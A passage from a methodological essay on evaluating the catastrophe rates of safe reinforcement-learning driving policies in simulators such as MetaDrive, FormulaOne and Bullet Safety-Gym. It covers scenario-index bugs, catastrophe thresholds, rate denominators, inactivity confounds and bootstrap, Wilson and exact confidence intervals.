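"Seen" here refers to the road layout. Training placed new traffic on the road at every reset, so a policy that had driven scenario 7 five times could have memorized the bends but had probably never met the cars it met there in the test. An overlap check should therefore report map matches and traffic matches separately.

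### Where the remainder was taken

In June, Tetteh and Fleming blamed MetaDrive's scenario sampler for taking the remainder. In September, they described this step as part of their evaluation procedure. The second account fits the other evidence better, since the documented way to choose a scenario in MetaDrive is to set a range and request an index inside it, without taking a remainder.

Horizon Robotics' *Source code for alf.environments.suite_metadrive* (2021) shows how code outside the simulator can introduce a remainder. The code is a wrapper, a layer between a training library and the simulator. According to its comments, MetaDrive requires a requested index to lie within the predefined range. To guarantee this, the wrapper takes the remainder and adds the start of the range before passing the index on. Horizon Robotics wrote the wrapper for an older version of MetaDrive, so it does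 not prove where Tetteh and Fleming's remainder came from, but it does show that a wrapper can turn a request the simulator would have refused into an apparently normal episode.

The wrapper can also change a valid request. With a range of 300 scenarios starting at 1000, dividing index 1000 by 300 leaves a remainder of 100, so the wrapper loads scenario 1100 instead. By default, the wrapper uses a pool of 5,000 scenarios and picks the start of the range at random between 0 and 9,999 each time the program loads. If training and testing run as separate programs with these defaults, there is about a 75% chance that their pools overlap.

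The June description of 100 scenarios as MetaDrive's default is also doubtful. MetaDrive's *Configuration* lists a default of one scenario for the standard simulator. Defaults differ between MetaDrive's environments, so the 100 may come from another environment or from Tetteh and Fleming's own code. Evaluators should print the running simulator's settings and save them with the results.

To detect the remainder operation wherever it occurs, the evaluator can request an index just past the end of the pool, such as 10007 from a pool of 0 to 9,999, using the same function as the real evaluation. A sound setup stops with an error. If an episode starts instead, the evaluator compares the reported index and the map's fingerprint with those of scenario 7. If a wrapper changed the index before the simulator received it, the reported index will usually be 7. If the simulator reports 10007 but builds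 the map of scenario 7, the fault is in the code that selects the map. This test would have taken a few minutes before the June evaluation, and repeating it after the fix would have shown that the fix had failed.

### Traffic that changes at every reset

Even with correct indices, a test may not be repeatable. Tetteh and Fleming found in September that MetaDrive can generate new traffic at every reset, independently of the scenario index. Two evaluations of the same index can therefore have the same road but different cars. The earlier evaluation had this fault, so the baseline and the vision-language variant drove the same twenty layouts in different traffic. One policy might have crashed on scenario 12 because a lorry was in its lane, while the lane was empty for the other.

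To detect this, the evaluator starts two fresh simulators, resets both to the same index, and lists the type, position and speed of every vehicle before anything moves. If the map codes match but the vehicle lists differ, the index does not control the traffic.

Random traffic is useful in training and harmless in a test if the evaluator records it. Tetteh and Fleming's final protocol fixes the traffic, so every policy meets the same starting vehicles on each road. An evaluator can instead include several traffic arrangements per road in the test list, which shows more about how a policy copes with other drivers. Either way, two policies will not have identical encounters. In MetaDrive's default traffic mode, the other cars stand still until the tested car comes near, so a slow policy sets them moving later than a fast one.

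### State left over from earlier episodes

Tetteh and Fleming also found that a simulator carries some of its state from one episode into the next. If they ran twenty scenarios in one simulator, the result on the eighth could depend on the first seven. Two policies that drove differently in the early scenarios could then face different conditions later, even with the same indices. The episodes would also not be independent, which matters for any interval calculated from them.

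To test whether one scenario affects the next, the evaluator fixes the traffic, turns off any randomness in the policy's actions, and has the policy drive scenario A in a fresh simulator. In a second fresh simulator, the same policy drives scenario B and then A. If the two drives through A differ at any step, something from B has carried over. Driving the whole list of scenarios forwards and then backwards applies the same check to many pairs at once. The simple remedy, which Tetteh and Fleming adopted, is to use a new simulator for every episode.

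They confirmed the remedy by repeating five episodes, and got identical returns, costs and episode lengths. This is encouraging, but five repeats would miss a fault that affects one scenario in ten 59% of the time. Repeating all 50 scenarios would take at most 50,000 steps. At the 60 steps per second that their baseline training on Hard averaged, that is less than 15 minutes, plus the time to start the simulators. Exact repetition shows that the test is stable, but not that the scenarios are unseen, because a policy driving on its training roads would repeat just as exactly.

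### A simulator that ignores the index

Tetteh and Fleming also tested both methods in Bullet Safety-Gym, a set of safe-learning tasks with a different physics engine. In their task, a car must reach a goal in a room with eight hazardous puddles and a moving box. In June they presented indices 10000 to 10019 as held out here as well. In September they reported that Bullet Safety-Gym does not reproduce the same first observation when given the same index twice. Every episode had therefore started from a random arrangement, not one selected by its index.

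Two resets with the same index should give identical first observations. If they differ, the index does not fully determine the scenario. A second check is to launch the program twice with different indices. If the first observations match, the random-number generator starts from the same point at every launch, and the evaluation may be replaying a short series of arrangements already used in training.

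If the arrangements are random, the problem is less serious than in MetaDrive. Training is unlikely to have used exactly the same positions, so the episodes still give a fair estimate of the in-distribution catastrophe rate. But the evaluator cannot replay a failure to study it, or test two policies in the same situation. Tetteh and Fleming therefore raised the number of episodes per training run from 20 to 200 and treated the episodes as unmatched. An evaluator who needs matched episodes would have to save the positions of the car, goal, puddles and box, and restore them at each reset.

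## Defining a catastrophe and counting it

Once the test scenarios are fixed, the evaluator has to turn each drive into a yes or a no. This takes a severity measure $h$, which gives every episode a number, and a line $t$. The catastrophe rate over $n$ episodes is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[h(\tau_i) > t\right]$$

where $\tau_i$ is the record of episode $i$, and the bracket equals 1 if the severity is above the line and 0 otherwise. A different measure, line or episode length can change the rate, and sometimes the ranking of two policies, without any change in how they drive.

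*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) defines a catastrophic action as one that a human overseer finds unacceptable under any circumstances. A car that is learning may drive slowly, for example, but it may never hit a pedestrian. This definition is a sensible start, but an evaluator with thousands of episodes needs a rule that a program can apply.

### Any collision, a severity line or accumulated cost

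The simplest rule counts every episode with a collision as a catastrophe. Schmidt, Rietsch and colleagues (2022) used this rule in *How to Learn from Risk* for six simulated traffic scenarios, including turns, a roundabout and a motorway merge. A crash ends the drive, and an episode's cost is 1 if it has a crash and 0 otherwise. The average cost is therefore the crash rate, and for their own method they set a limit of 0.001 on it, or one crash in 1,000 drives.

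The drawback of counting every collision as a catastrophe is that a bump at walking pace counts as much as a head-on crash. Being hit from behind at a red light also counts, unless the evaluator adds a rule about fault.

A severity line removes the minor bumps. The evaluator could use impact speed, but the change in the car's own velocity is a better guide to what happens to the people inside. If a car of mass $m_1$ hits a vehicle of mass $m_2$ at closing speed $v$ and the two lock together, the car's velocity changes by

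$$\Delta v = \frac{m_2}{m_1 + m_2}\,v$$

At a closing speed of 50 km/h, a 1,500 kg car undergoes a velocity change ($\Delta v$) of 25 km/h if it hits an identical car and about 45 km/h if it hits a 15-tonne lorry. Injury researchers fit curves to records of real crashes to give the probability of serious injury at each $\Delta v$, often using the form $P = 1/(1 + e^{-(a + b\Delta v)})$. The evaluator can then set the catastrophe threshold at a stated injury risk, such as 10%. Pedestrian crashes and side impacts need different curves.

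This takes more logging, because the program has to save both vehicles' velocities just before contact. The time step also limits the precision of the result. A car braking hard at 8 m/s² loses about 3 km/h in a step of a tenth of a second.

The third option is to add up the cost over an episode and compare the total with a threshold. The simulator already returns the cost, and training constrains its average. The total also captures long stretches of bad driving without any hard impact. But if every unsafe step has the same cost, the total measures only how long the danger lasted, not how severe it was.

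### What a cost above 4d catches

Tetteh and Fleming counted a drive as a catastrophe if its accumulated cost exceeded $4d = 100$. When each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost, as in MetaDrive, and drives continue after a collision or a departure from the road, this means more than ten seconds of unsafe driving, in one stretch or several. The following four invented drives show how this definition applies.

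| Drive | Cost | Any collision | Impact above 30 km/h | Cost above 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits an oncoming car at 80 km/h and bounces clear after 3 steps | 3 | yes | yes | no |
| Hits five cars in turn at 60 km/h, 3 steps each | 15 | yes | yes | no |
| Drives slowly along the verge for 101 steps | 101 | no | no | yes |
| Touches a parked car at 3 km/h and leans on it for 15 seconds | 150 | yes | no | yes |

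The car that hits five others does not even commit a violation, because its cost is below 25. A violent crash can still reach a cost of 100 if the wreck stays pinned against something, so whether it counts depends on how the vehicles come to rest.

This definition of a catastrophe fits badly with the reason for the research. In June, Tetteh and Fleming called collisions at race speed "instantaneous and irreversible". Much of their work used FormulaOne, a simulated race track where each step lasts 0.04 seconds and adds 1 to the cost if the car is touching a barrier. An instantaneous collision adds 1 or 2, but a catastrophe requires more than four seconds of contact. In Bullet Safety-Gym, where episodes last 500 steps, the car has to spend over a fifth of the episode in puddles or against the moving box before it counts as a catastrophe.

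The catastrophe threshold also rises with the training budget. On FormulaOne, Tetteh and Fleming trained some policies with budgets of 15 and 35 as well as 25. The 4d rule would set the thresholds for budgets of 15, 25 and 35 at 60, 100 and 140, so a looser budget would lower the catastrophe rate even if the driving stayed the same. A threshold in physical units, such as ten seconds off the road or a velocity change of 30 km/h, avoids this problem.

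The catastrophe rate also depends on when an episode ends. If the evaluator stopped every drive at its first unsafe step, no episode's total cost could exceed 1, and every policy would have a catastrophe rate of zero.

### Reporting more than one threshold

One pair of training runs on Hard, both with training seed 3141, shows that the choice of cost threshold can change which policy looks safer. The baseline exceeded a cost of 25 in 30% of its 50 episodes and the vision-language variant in 38%. Above 100, the order reverses, with 26% for the baseline and 20% for the variant. These are differences of three or four episodes and may be chance, but a reader given only one threshold would not see the reversal.

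In the pooled results on Medium, the baseline had slightly fewer violations than the variant (32.8% against 36.0%) and slightly fewer catastrophes (26.0% against 28.0%), but its average cost was much higher (176.4 against 129.9). Episodes below each threshold can add only a limited amount to the average, so we can estimate that the baseline's catastrophes cost between 588 and 672 on average, and the variant's between 378 and 457. That is about a minute of unsafe driving against about 40 seconds, a difference the catastrophe rate does not measure.

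A better report gives the share of episodes above several costs, for example 0, 25, 100 and 300, or plots the whole curve. When costs are whole numbers, the average cost $\mathbb{E}[C]$ is the sum of that curve:

$$\mathbb{E}[C] = \sum_{c=0}^{\infty} \Pr(C > c)$$

On Medium, the variant's curve is higher at 25 and 100, yet its sum is lower, so the two curves must cross. The evaluator should still name one main threshold before the test, because it is easy to pick one afterwards that favours the new method.

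Catastrophe counts should also reflect severity. Reporting the number of collisions above 30 km/h alongside the total would distinguish a policy that often scrapes other cars from one that rarely crashes but does so at speed.

### The same drive under different benchmark rules

Benchmarks define a failed drive differently, even when they use the same simulator. Huang (2021), in *End-to-end Methods for Autonomous Driving in Simulation*, describes three sets of rules for CARLA. In CoRL2017, a drive succeeds if the car reaches its goal in time, and collisions are recorded but don't end the run. In NoCrash, a collision above a set magnitude ends the run as a failure. The later Leaderboard scores each route by multiplying the share completed by a penalty factor, then averages the scores over all routes. The factor starts at 1 and shrinks with each offence. Hitting a pedestrian multiplies it by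 0.5, and running a stop sign multiplies it by 0.8.

Suppose a car hits a pedestrian hard, carries on and reaches its goal in time. The drive is a success under CoRL2017, a failure under NoCrash, and scores 0.5 on the Leaderboard. A car that stops harmlessly halfway along the route also scores 0.5, and one that completes the route but runs three stop signs scores about 0.51 ($0.8^3$). Because the penalties multiply, hitting the first pedestrian lowers the score by 0.5, but hitting the third lowers it by only 0.125. Huang concludes that the score is not a reliable proxy for good driving.

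The rules for failing a drive still differed in 2025. Touching a lane marking counted as a failure for Khanzada and Kwon but not for Cornelisse and colleagues. A car that crosses a line to get around an obstacle therefore fails only the first test, so the failure rates from the two tests are barely comparable.

### Per step, per episode or per kilometre

Every rate also needs a denominator. Saunders and colleagues trained an agent to play the video game Pong and defined a catastrophe as the paddle going near the bottom of the screen. A classifier trained on a human's decisions blocked these moves, so the researchers counted attempts. The agent attempted a catastrophe in about 1 in 100,000 frames, or about 1 in 100 episodes. The same behaviour therefore gives a rate a thousand times lower when counted per frame than when counted per episode.

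If each step carries the same independent risk $p$, an episode of $T$ steps contains at least one catastrophe with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^T \approx pT$$

where the approximation holds as long as $pT$ is small. With $p$ at 1 in 100,000, the result is 1% for 1,000 steps, 9.5% for 10,000 and 63% for 100,000. At MetaDrive's ten steps per second, this risk would mean a catastrophe every 2.8 hours, or about every 110 km at 40 km/h. Few people would accept a car like that, however good the figure per step looks.

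A per-step count should include only the first step of each catastrophe. Otherwise a car that stays against a barrier for 50 steps adds 50 to the count. A per-episode rate can undercount, because three crashes in one drive count as one. It also rises with the length of the drive. Suppose one policy crashes in 2% of its 200-metre drives and another in 5% of its one-kilometre drives. The first has the lower per-episode rate but twice as many crashes per kilometre (0.10 compared with 0.05).

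The policy should also be frozen before catastrophes are counted. In Pong, the agent trained by Saunders and colleagues attempted catastrophes in 1.2% of episodes while it was still learning. The rate fell to 0.3% with learning switched off, and to zero with random actions switched off as well. They attribute this to the agent gradually forgetting how bad catastrophes are when it rarely encounters them. Training logs were also misleading in Bullet Safety-Gym. Late in the longer training runs, average cost was 25.6 for the vision-language variant and 43.0 for the baseline, but the finished policies had catastrophe rates of 11.3% and 12.5%, respectively.

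The FormulaOne results show how much distance can matter with real data. Tetteh and Fleming measured both path length and net progress, meaning how much closer the car got to its next goal. The last two columns below show the share of episodes in violation divided by the average distance.

| Method | Episodes in violation | Path length | Net progress | Violations per 100 units of path | Violations per 100 units of progress |
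|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, which ignores cost | 74.0% | 5.69 | 2.29 | 13.0 | 32.3 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 22.7% | 3.47 | 1.05 | 6.5 | 21.7 |
| Variant without the confidence factor | 16.0% | 2.14 | 0.55 | 7.5 | 29.3 |
| Full variant | 13.2% | 2.31 | 0.40 | 5.7 | 33.4 |

The full variant has the fewest violations per episode but the most per unit of progress, slightly more than plain PPO, which is not trained to limit cost. For catastrophes, the order of the four methods is the same with either denominator. The PPO-Lagrangian policies here also had different training settings from the variants, so the table shows how the choice of denominator can change a ranking, but not which method is better.

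### Low cost earned by standing still

All of these FormulaOne policies drove poorly. The track has seven stages, and its hardest version, L2, has 200 barriers, many of them near the goals. Tetteh and Fleming ran 50 episodes for each of 20 training runs, and the car did not complete a stage in any of the 1,000 episodes. A car that hardly moves meets few barriers, so it can stay within a cost budget without having learned to avoid them.

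Across the averages of the six methods they tested, cost had a correlation of 0.978 with path length. Tetteh and Fleming conclude that lower cost on this track largely reflects less movement. The figure makes the link look tighter than it is. Two methods that travelled far and hit a lot account for most of it. The other four had nearly the same path lengths, between 1.91 and 2.31, but their average costs still differed by a factor of 2.5. Across 950 individual episodes the correlation was only 0.382, so a straight-line relation with distance explains about 15% of the variation in cost. (The other 50 episodes came from a run that had saved only its untrained starting policy. Including them would have raised one method's catastrophe rate from 6.0% to 20.7%, so it is worth checking that every saved policy is a trained one.)

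In June, Tetteh and Fleming described the full variant as the only method that kept a substantial return on this track while holding cost within budget in most runs. Its return late in training was 31.8, but this included the CLIP bonus, which hid the lack of progress. Without the bonus, the finished policies averaged a return of 0.06. CLIP gave a fairly high score to almost any image, so a car could collect the bonus at every step without going anywhere.

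Inactivity also affects MetaDrive's Hard setting, where the variant had its best result. Tetteh and Fleming counted the episodes in that setting with no cost and a return below 20. Most of MetaDrive's reward comes from distance, so the car covered little ground in these episodes. None of them can also be catastrophes, so the two groups can be counted separately.

| Outcome on Hard | Baseline | Vision-language variant |
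|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 31.6% | 19.4% |
| No cost and a return below 20 | 5.2% | 28.6% |
| All other episodes | 63.2% | 52.0% |

The variant had fewer catastrophes, but it also had fewer episodes in which the car got going and avoided a catastrophe. Without the inactive episodes, the catastrophe rates are 33.3% and 27.2%, and the gap shrinks from 12.2 percentage points to about 6. This suggests that inactivity could account for a good part of the improvement. The smaller gap is not a corrected estimate, however, because the variant may have stood still on roads that were unusually easy or hard.

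Tetteh and Fleming say the inactive episodes were concentrated in two of the variant's ten training runs. But 143 of the 500 episodes (28.6%) were inactive, and two runs supply only 100 episodes, so at least 43 inactive episodes came from the other eight runs.

### Remedies for inactivity

The easiest remedy is to report progress next to the catastrophe rate. In the left-turn scenario of Schmidt and colleagues, their method had no crashes and a return of 150, while PPO crashed in 8% of drives and had a return of 141. The safer policy also drove at least as well. On the motorway merge, their method again had no crashes, but its return was 5, against 45 for PPO with a 2% crash rate. They suspect that the available actions suited their method badly there. Whatever the cause, the zero crash rates in the two scenarios mean quite different things. (Both are also somewhat flattering, since the researchers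 selected low-crash policies from each training run and reported the highest returns among them.)

Two numbers don't always give a ranking, so someone still has to decide how much progress is worth an extra crash. They also need a good measure of progress. Return was a poor one on FormulaOne because of the bonus, and it is a poor one on MetaDrive because it mostly duplicates cost. Across 36 training runs on MetaDrive, average return and average cost had a correlation of −0.995. In each of the three settings, the method with the higher cost lost between 4 and 5.5 points of return per extra unit of cost. That is close to MetaDrive's crash penalty of 5, which the simulator apparently applied at every unsafe step. The share of the route completed would have been a more informative measure.

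A stricter option is a minimum-progress condition, which counts a drive as safe only if it avoids a catastrophe and covers, say, half the route. In CoRL2017, for example, the car must reach its goal within the time the best route would take at 10 km/h. Tetteh and Fleming apply a looser condition to FormulaOne, where they don't count low cost as safe driving if the return is near zero. But standing still is sometimes right. A car behind a broken-down lorry may have no safe way past, and a strict time limit would count waiting as a failure. The cut-off is also arbitrary, so the evaluator should choose it in advance and report stalled drives as a separate outcome, as in the table for Hard. Deleting them would mean that each policy was evaluated on a different set of roads.

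A policy can't lower its catastrophe rate per kilometre by standing still, but the rate is unreliable for policies that hardly move. A car that never leaves its starting point has a rate of zero divided by zero, and one that crashes after two metres has 500 crashes per kilometre. The evaluator should therefore divide total catastrophes by total distance instead of averaging the rates of single drives. A long empty motorway can still hide a bad record at junctions, and a car that drives in circles adds distance without making progress. Measuring distance along the planned route solves the problem of circles, but the evaluator also needs a separate rate per junction crossed.

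## Bootstrap intervals for one policy's catastrophe rate

One of the baseline policies that Tetteh and Fleming tested on Medium in June had catastrophes in 5 of its 20 episodes, a rate of 25%. On 20 other roads, the same policy might have had 3 or 8 catastrophes. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the observed count reasonably well. If evaluators repeated a test many times with fresh scenarios and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true rate.

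### The estimate and its standard error

A fixed policy drives once through each of $n$ scenarios drawn independently from the stated distribution, and $k$ of the drives are catastrophes. The estimated catastrophe rate is $\hat{p} = k/n$. The true rate $p$ is the share of drives that would be catastrophes over an unlimited number of scenarios from the same distribution.

Some scenarios are far more dangerous than others, but this does not complicate the calculation. Each drive on a freshly drawn scenario ends in a catastrophe with probability $p$, so the count follows a binomial distribution:

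$$\Pr(K = k) = \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

The standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

For 5 catastrophes in 20 episodes, the standard error is 9.7 percentage points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives the textbook (Wald) interval, 6.0% to 44.0%. The interval narrows slowly with more episodes. At a rate of 25%, the margin on each side is 19 points with 20 episodes, 6 points with 200 and 1.9 points with 2,000.

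The formula assumes that episodes are independent. If a deterministic policy drives each of the twenty roads twice in fixed traffic, the count becomes 10 in 40 and the standard error falls to 6.8 points, but the correct $n$ is still 20 because each second drive repeats the first. The June episodes were not fully independent either, because their shared simulator kept state between them, but the calculations below treat them as independent for illustration.

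### The episode bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates the same uncertainty by simulation. Bradley Efron and Robert Tibshirani described it in a 1986 survey that Tetteh and Fleming cite in both papers. For a catastrophe rate, the steps are:

1. List the $n$ outcomes, with 1 for a catastrophe and 0 for any other episode.
2. Draw $n$ outcomes from the list at random with replacement, so that some episodes appear several times and others not at all.
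3. Compute the catastrophe rate in this resample.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 $B$ times, for example 10,000 times.
5. Sort the $B$ rates and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of the interval.

Ideally, the evaluator would draw thousands of new sets of scenarios and see how much the rate varied between them, but that would take thousands of times as much simulation. The bootstrap instead resamples the observed episodes, which are the best available estimate of the full distribution. The differences between the resampled rates and $\hat{p}$ approximate the unknown difference between $\hat{p}$ and $p$. The approximation depends on how closely the sample resembles the distribution it came from, so it is bad when the sample lacks something important, such as any catastrophes.

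For yes-or-no outcomes, the simulation is unnecessary because any statistics package can compute the distribution directly. Each draw in step 2 picks a catastrophe with probability $k/n$, so the number of catastrophes in a resample is binomial with $n$ draws and probability $k/n$. With $k = 5$ and $n = 20$, 2.4% of resamples have at most one catastrophe and 98.6% have at most nine. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are therefore 2 and 9 catastrophes, and the interval is 10% to 45%.

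### Wilson and exact intervals

Two older methods calculate an interval from $k$ and $n$ alone. The Wilson interval, from 1927, contains every rate $p$ that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the estimate, where the standard error comes from the candidate rate $p$ instead of from $\hat{p}$. Solving for $p$ gives

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

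*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), a paper about evaluating AI agents that operate computers, recommends this interval for success rates over repeated attempts. It argues against the Wald interval mainly because that interval has zero width when all attempts succeed or all fail.

The exact interval, also called Clopper–Pearson, uses the binomial distribution without approximation. Its upper end is the rate at which the probability of a count of $k$ or fewer is 2.5%. Its lower end is the rate at which the probability of a count of $k$ or more is 2.5%. Another option is a Bayesian interval, which starts from a prior distribution over possible rates, often one that treats all rates as equally likely, and updates it with the count.

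| Method | 5 catastrophes in 20 | 0 catastrophes in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 6.0% to 44.0% | 0% to 0% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 10% to 45% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 11.2% to 46.9% | 0% to 16.1% |
| Exact | 8.7% to 49.1% | 0% to 16.8% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely | 11.3% to 47.2% | 0.1% to 16.1% |

The choice of method matters a great deal when the policy has no catastrophes, but hardly at all when it has 5. With 5, all five methods give intervals so wide that they include catastrophe rates from one road in ten to more than four in ten.

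### When the test has no catastrophes

On Hard, the June variant policy with training seed 123 had no catastrophes in its 20 episodes. Every resample of those episodes also has no catastrophes, so the bootstrap interval is 0% to 0% however many resamples the program draws. Taken literally, this interval means the policy will never have a catastrophe, which 20 episodes are too few to show.

For the exact upper limit, we set the probability of a clean test, $(1-p)^n$, to 2.5%. With $n = 20$, this gives

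$$p = 1 - 0.025^{1/20} = 16.8\%$$

The earlier limit of about $3/n$ for a test with no catastrophes is known as the rule of three. It puts the full 5% risk of error on the upper side, and the 3 comes from a logarithm:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 20 episodes the rule gives 15%, slightly above the exact one-sided limit of 13.9%. A two-sided interval leaves 2.5% in each tail, so the same derivation gives about $3.7/n$. A report should state which limit it uses, because the two-sided one is almost a quarter higher.

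Some recent AI evaluations handle zero counts well. *LatentMD* (2026) tested whether language models correctly mark the beginning and end of formatted text. Two small models made no errors on the 180 prompts in one test category, and the paper gives their error rate as 0.0% with a Wilson interval of 0.0% to 2.1%.

The Bullet Safety-Gym results show how misleading a short test with no catastrophes can be. In June, two policies, one from each method, each had no catastrophes in 20 episodes. Both had been trained for two million steps with training seed 123. In September, Tetteh and Fleming reported results from 200 episodes for policies with the same methods, training seeds and training lengths. The catastrophe rates were 11.0% for the baseline and 15.0% for the variant. Both rates are within the exact interval from the 20-episode tests, 0% to 16.8%, but a bootstrap interval from those tests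 would have been 0% to 0% and excluded both.

Chance probably does not explain the whole change. Across all twelve Bullet policies, the June tests had 15 catastrophes in 240 episodes, compared with about 31 expected at the September rates. A gap that large would be unlikely if the episodes were sampled independently. The two papers do not show that the saved policies were the same, and the June episodes may have repeated a small number of arrangements.

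### Six collisions against none in 5,000 scenarios

A zero count over thousands of independent scenarios can support a much lower limit. In *Meta-Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Fast Adaptation of Interactive Policies*, Yan, Vamvoudakis and Liu (2026) simulated a car merging from a ramp into a motorway lane among eight other vehicles. The vehicles follow their paths automatically, so a policy controls only acceleration and braking. A task is one combination of driving styles for the eight other vehicles, and some styles give more weight to keeping speed than to leaving a safe gap.

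Yan and colleagues trained a "meta-policy" to adapt quickly to new driving styles and compared it with an ordinary policy already trained on a different task. They trained both policies further on each test task before the evaluation. A third policy, the reference, was the solution for the test task itself. They drew 50 tasks at random and ran each method from 100 random starting situations per task, or 5,000 scenarios per method.

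| Policy | Collisions | Observed rate | Exact interval if all 5,000 are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted meta-policy | 0 | 0% | 0% to 0.074% |
| Adapted ordinary policy | 6 | 0.12% | 0.044% to 0.26% |
| Reference | 0 | 0% | 0% to 0.074% |

If the collisions were independent, this would be moderate evidence that the meta-policy is safer. If both policies had the same collision rate, each of the six collisions would be equally likely to come from either policy, and the chance that all six came from the ordinary policy would be 1 in 64.

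But the 5,000 scenarios came from only 50 tasks. The 100 scenarios in a task share the same eight driving styles and the same adapted policy, so one bad adaptation could have caused all six collisions. The comparison would then be one bad task in 50 against none in 50, which is very weak evidence of a difference. Yan and colleagues report only the totals, so readers cannot tell how many tasks had a collision.

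A limit that makes no assumption about scenarios within a task has to use $n = 50$. The meta-policy had no collisions in any of the 50 tasks, so the exact two-sided limit is 7.1%, almost a hundred times the limit in the table. This is the worst case, in which an adapted policy either always crashes in a task or never does. The truth is probably in between. If $m$ scenarios per task have outcomes with correlation $\rho$, the variance of the measured rate grows by a factor of

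$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With 100 scenarios per task and a correlation of only 0.05, this factor is about 6. The 5,000 scenarios would be worth about 840 independent ones, and the rule of three would give a limit of roughly 0.36%. However, $\rho$ cannot be estimated from the data of a method with no collisions. Using 500 tasks with 10 scenarios each would have lowered the worst-case limit to 0.74% with the same number of test drives, but it would have required adapting ten times as many policies.

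Yan and colleagues also measured the merging car's closest distance to any other vehicle in each scenario. This distance averaged 15.0 metres for the meta-policy and 13.2 metres for the ordinary policy. The difference is consistent with the collision results and draws on every scenario. It is less informative about the few dangerous merges, because an average can rise while the closest encounters stay as close as before.

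### Mean cost, tail averages and rates per kilometre

The bootstrap becomes useful when the result is more than a count. Episode costs in MetaDrive are mostly zero with a few in the hundreds, and no standard distribution describes them well. To bootstrap the average cost, the evaluator replaces the ones and zeros in step 1 with the costs, and the rate in step 3 with their average. Tetteh and Fleming used this method in September for the average cost and return of each training run, resampling the run's episodes 10,000 times.

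The invented policy A had 95 episodes with a cost of 0 and five with a cost of 400. Its average of 20 was under the budget of 25, but the percentile bootstrap gives an interval of 4 to 40, so the test cannot show whether the policy's true average is within the budget.

A real policy in the September results was in a similar position. Of the 36 policies tested on MetaDrive, only the Medium baseline with training seed 789 had an average test cost below 25. Its average over 50 episodes was 17.0, with three catastrophes and one milder violation. If each catastrophe cost about 270, which fits these totals, the middle 95% of resamples would contain between zero and seven catastrophes, counting repeats, and the interval for average cost would run from roughly 1 to 39. Even the policy with the lowest average cost therefore did not clearly meet the budget.

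Rates per kilometre also need the bootstrap, because the total distance varies along with the number of catastrophes, especially if a crash ends the drive. Suppose 90 drives cover a full kilometre safely and ten crash after 400 metres. The rate is then 10 crashes in 94 km, or 0.106 per kilometre. A resample with more crashes also covers less distance, which raises the rate further. The bootstrap accounts for this if the evaluator resamples whole episodes and keeps each distance with its outcome. The interval here is 0.052 to 0.177 crashes per kilometre.

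Tail averages, such as the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes, are harder to estimate. With 50 episodes, that average uses only five of them. No resample can contain a cost higher than the worst one observed, so the upper end of the bootstrap interval is often too low. The bootstrap fails for the single worst cost, because about 64% of resamples of 50 episodes include the worst episode and so have the same maximum.

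### Percentile and bias-corrected intervals

When costs have a long upper tail, both ends of the percentile interval tend to be too low. A sample with few extreme episodes has a low average and also makes that average look more certain than it is. The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) bootstrap uses the same resamples but takes the interval's endpoints from different percentiles.

It makes two adjustments. The bias correction $z_0$ measures whether the resampled values lie evenly around the original estimate. It is zero if half of them are lower, counting ties as half. The acceleration $a$ measures how the standard error changes as the true value changes. For an average, it is the skewness of the data divided by $6\sqrt{n}$. For other statistics, software estimates it by leaving out one episode at a time. The method then replaces the 2.5th percentile with

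$$\Phi\left(z_0 + \frac{z_0 - 1.96}{1 - a(z_0 - 1.96)}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ converts a position on the normal curve into a percentage. The upper end uses $+1.96$ in both places.

For policy A, $z_0$ is about 0.065 and $a$ about 0.069, which moves the percentiles to 5.4 and 99.2. The interval was 4 to 40 and becomes 8 to 44. Because every nonzero cost of policy A is 400, we can check this against the Wilson interval for 5 in 100, multiplied by 400. That interval is 9 to 45, which is closer to the BCa interval, so the BCa interval is the better one here.

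BCa does not help when a test has no catastrophes. Every resampled rate is zero, so every percentile is zero too, and the skewness of the data cannot be calculated. The Wilson or exact interval remains the right choice.

### How many resamples are enough

The number of resamples $B$ affects only how accurately the program computes the bootstrap interval. In June, Tetteh and Fleming stated 5,000 resamples in the main text and 2,000 in the appendix, and in September they used 10,000. With 2,000 resamples, the value reported as the 2.5th percentile typically falls about 0.35 percentage points above or below that percentile level, and with 10,000, about 0.16. For average cost, either number is usually adequate.

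Intervals from small tests can be more sensitive to the random resampling because the possible rates lie far apart. With 5 catastrophes in 20 runs, a resample has a 2.43% chance of containing at most one catastrophe, just under the 2.5% cut-off. The program will therefore report a lower end of 5% instead of 10% roughly four times in ten with 2,000 resamples, and about three times in ten with 10,000. The direct binomial calculation gives 10% every time, which is another reason to avoid simulation for simple rates.

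A larger $B$ adds no information about the policy, because every resample draws from the same twenty episodes. A million resamples give a very stable interval of 10% to 45%, but only new scenarios can meaningfully narrow it. A report that mentions 10,000 resamples but not the number of episodes omits the more important figure.

### How often the intervals contain the true rate

The share of repeated tests in which an interval contains the true rate is its coverage. A 95% interval should have a coverage of 95%, but small samples often fall short. For the percentile bootstrap on a catastrophe rate, we can calculate a ceiling. Whenever the test has no catastrophes, the interval is 0% to 0% and misses any true rate above zero. The coverage can therefore be no higher than the probability of seeing at least one catastrophe:

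$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

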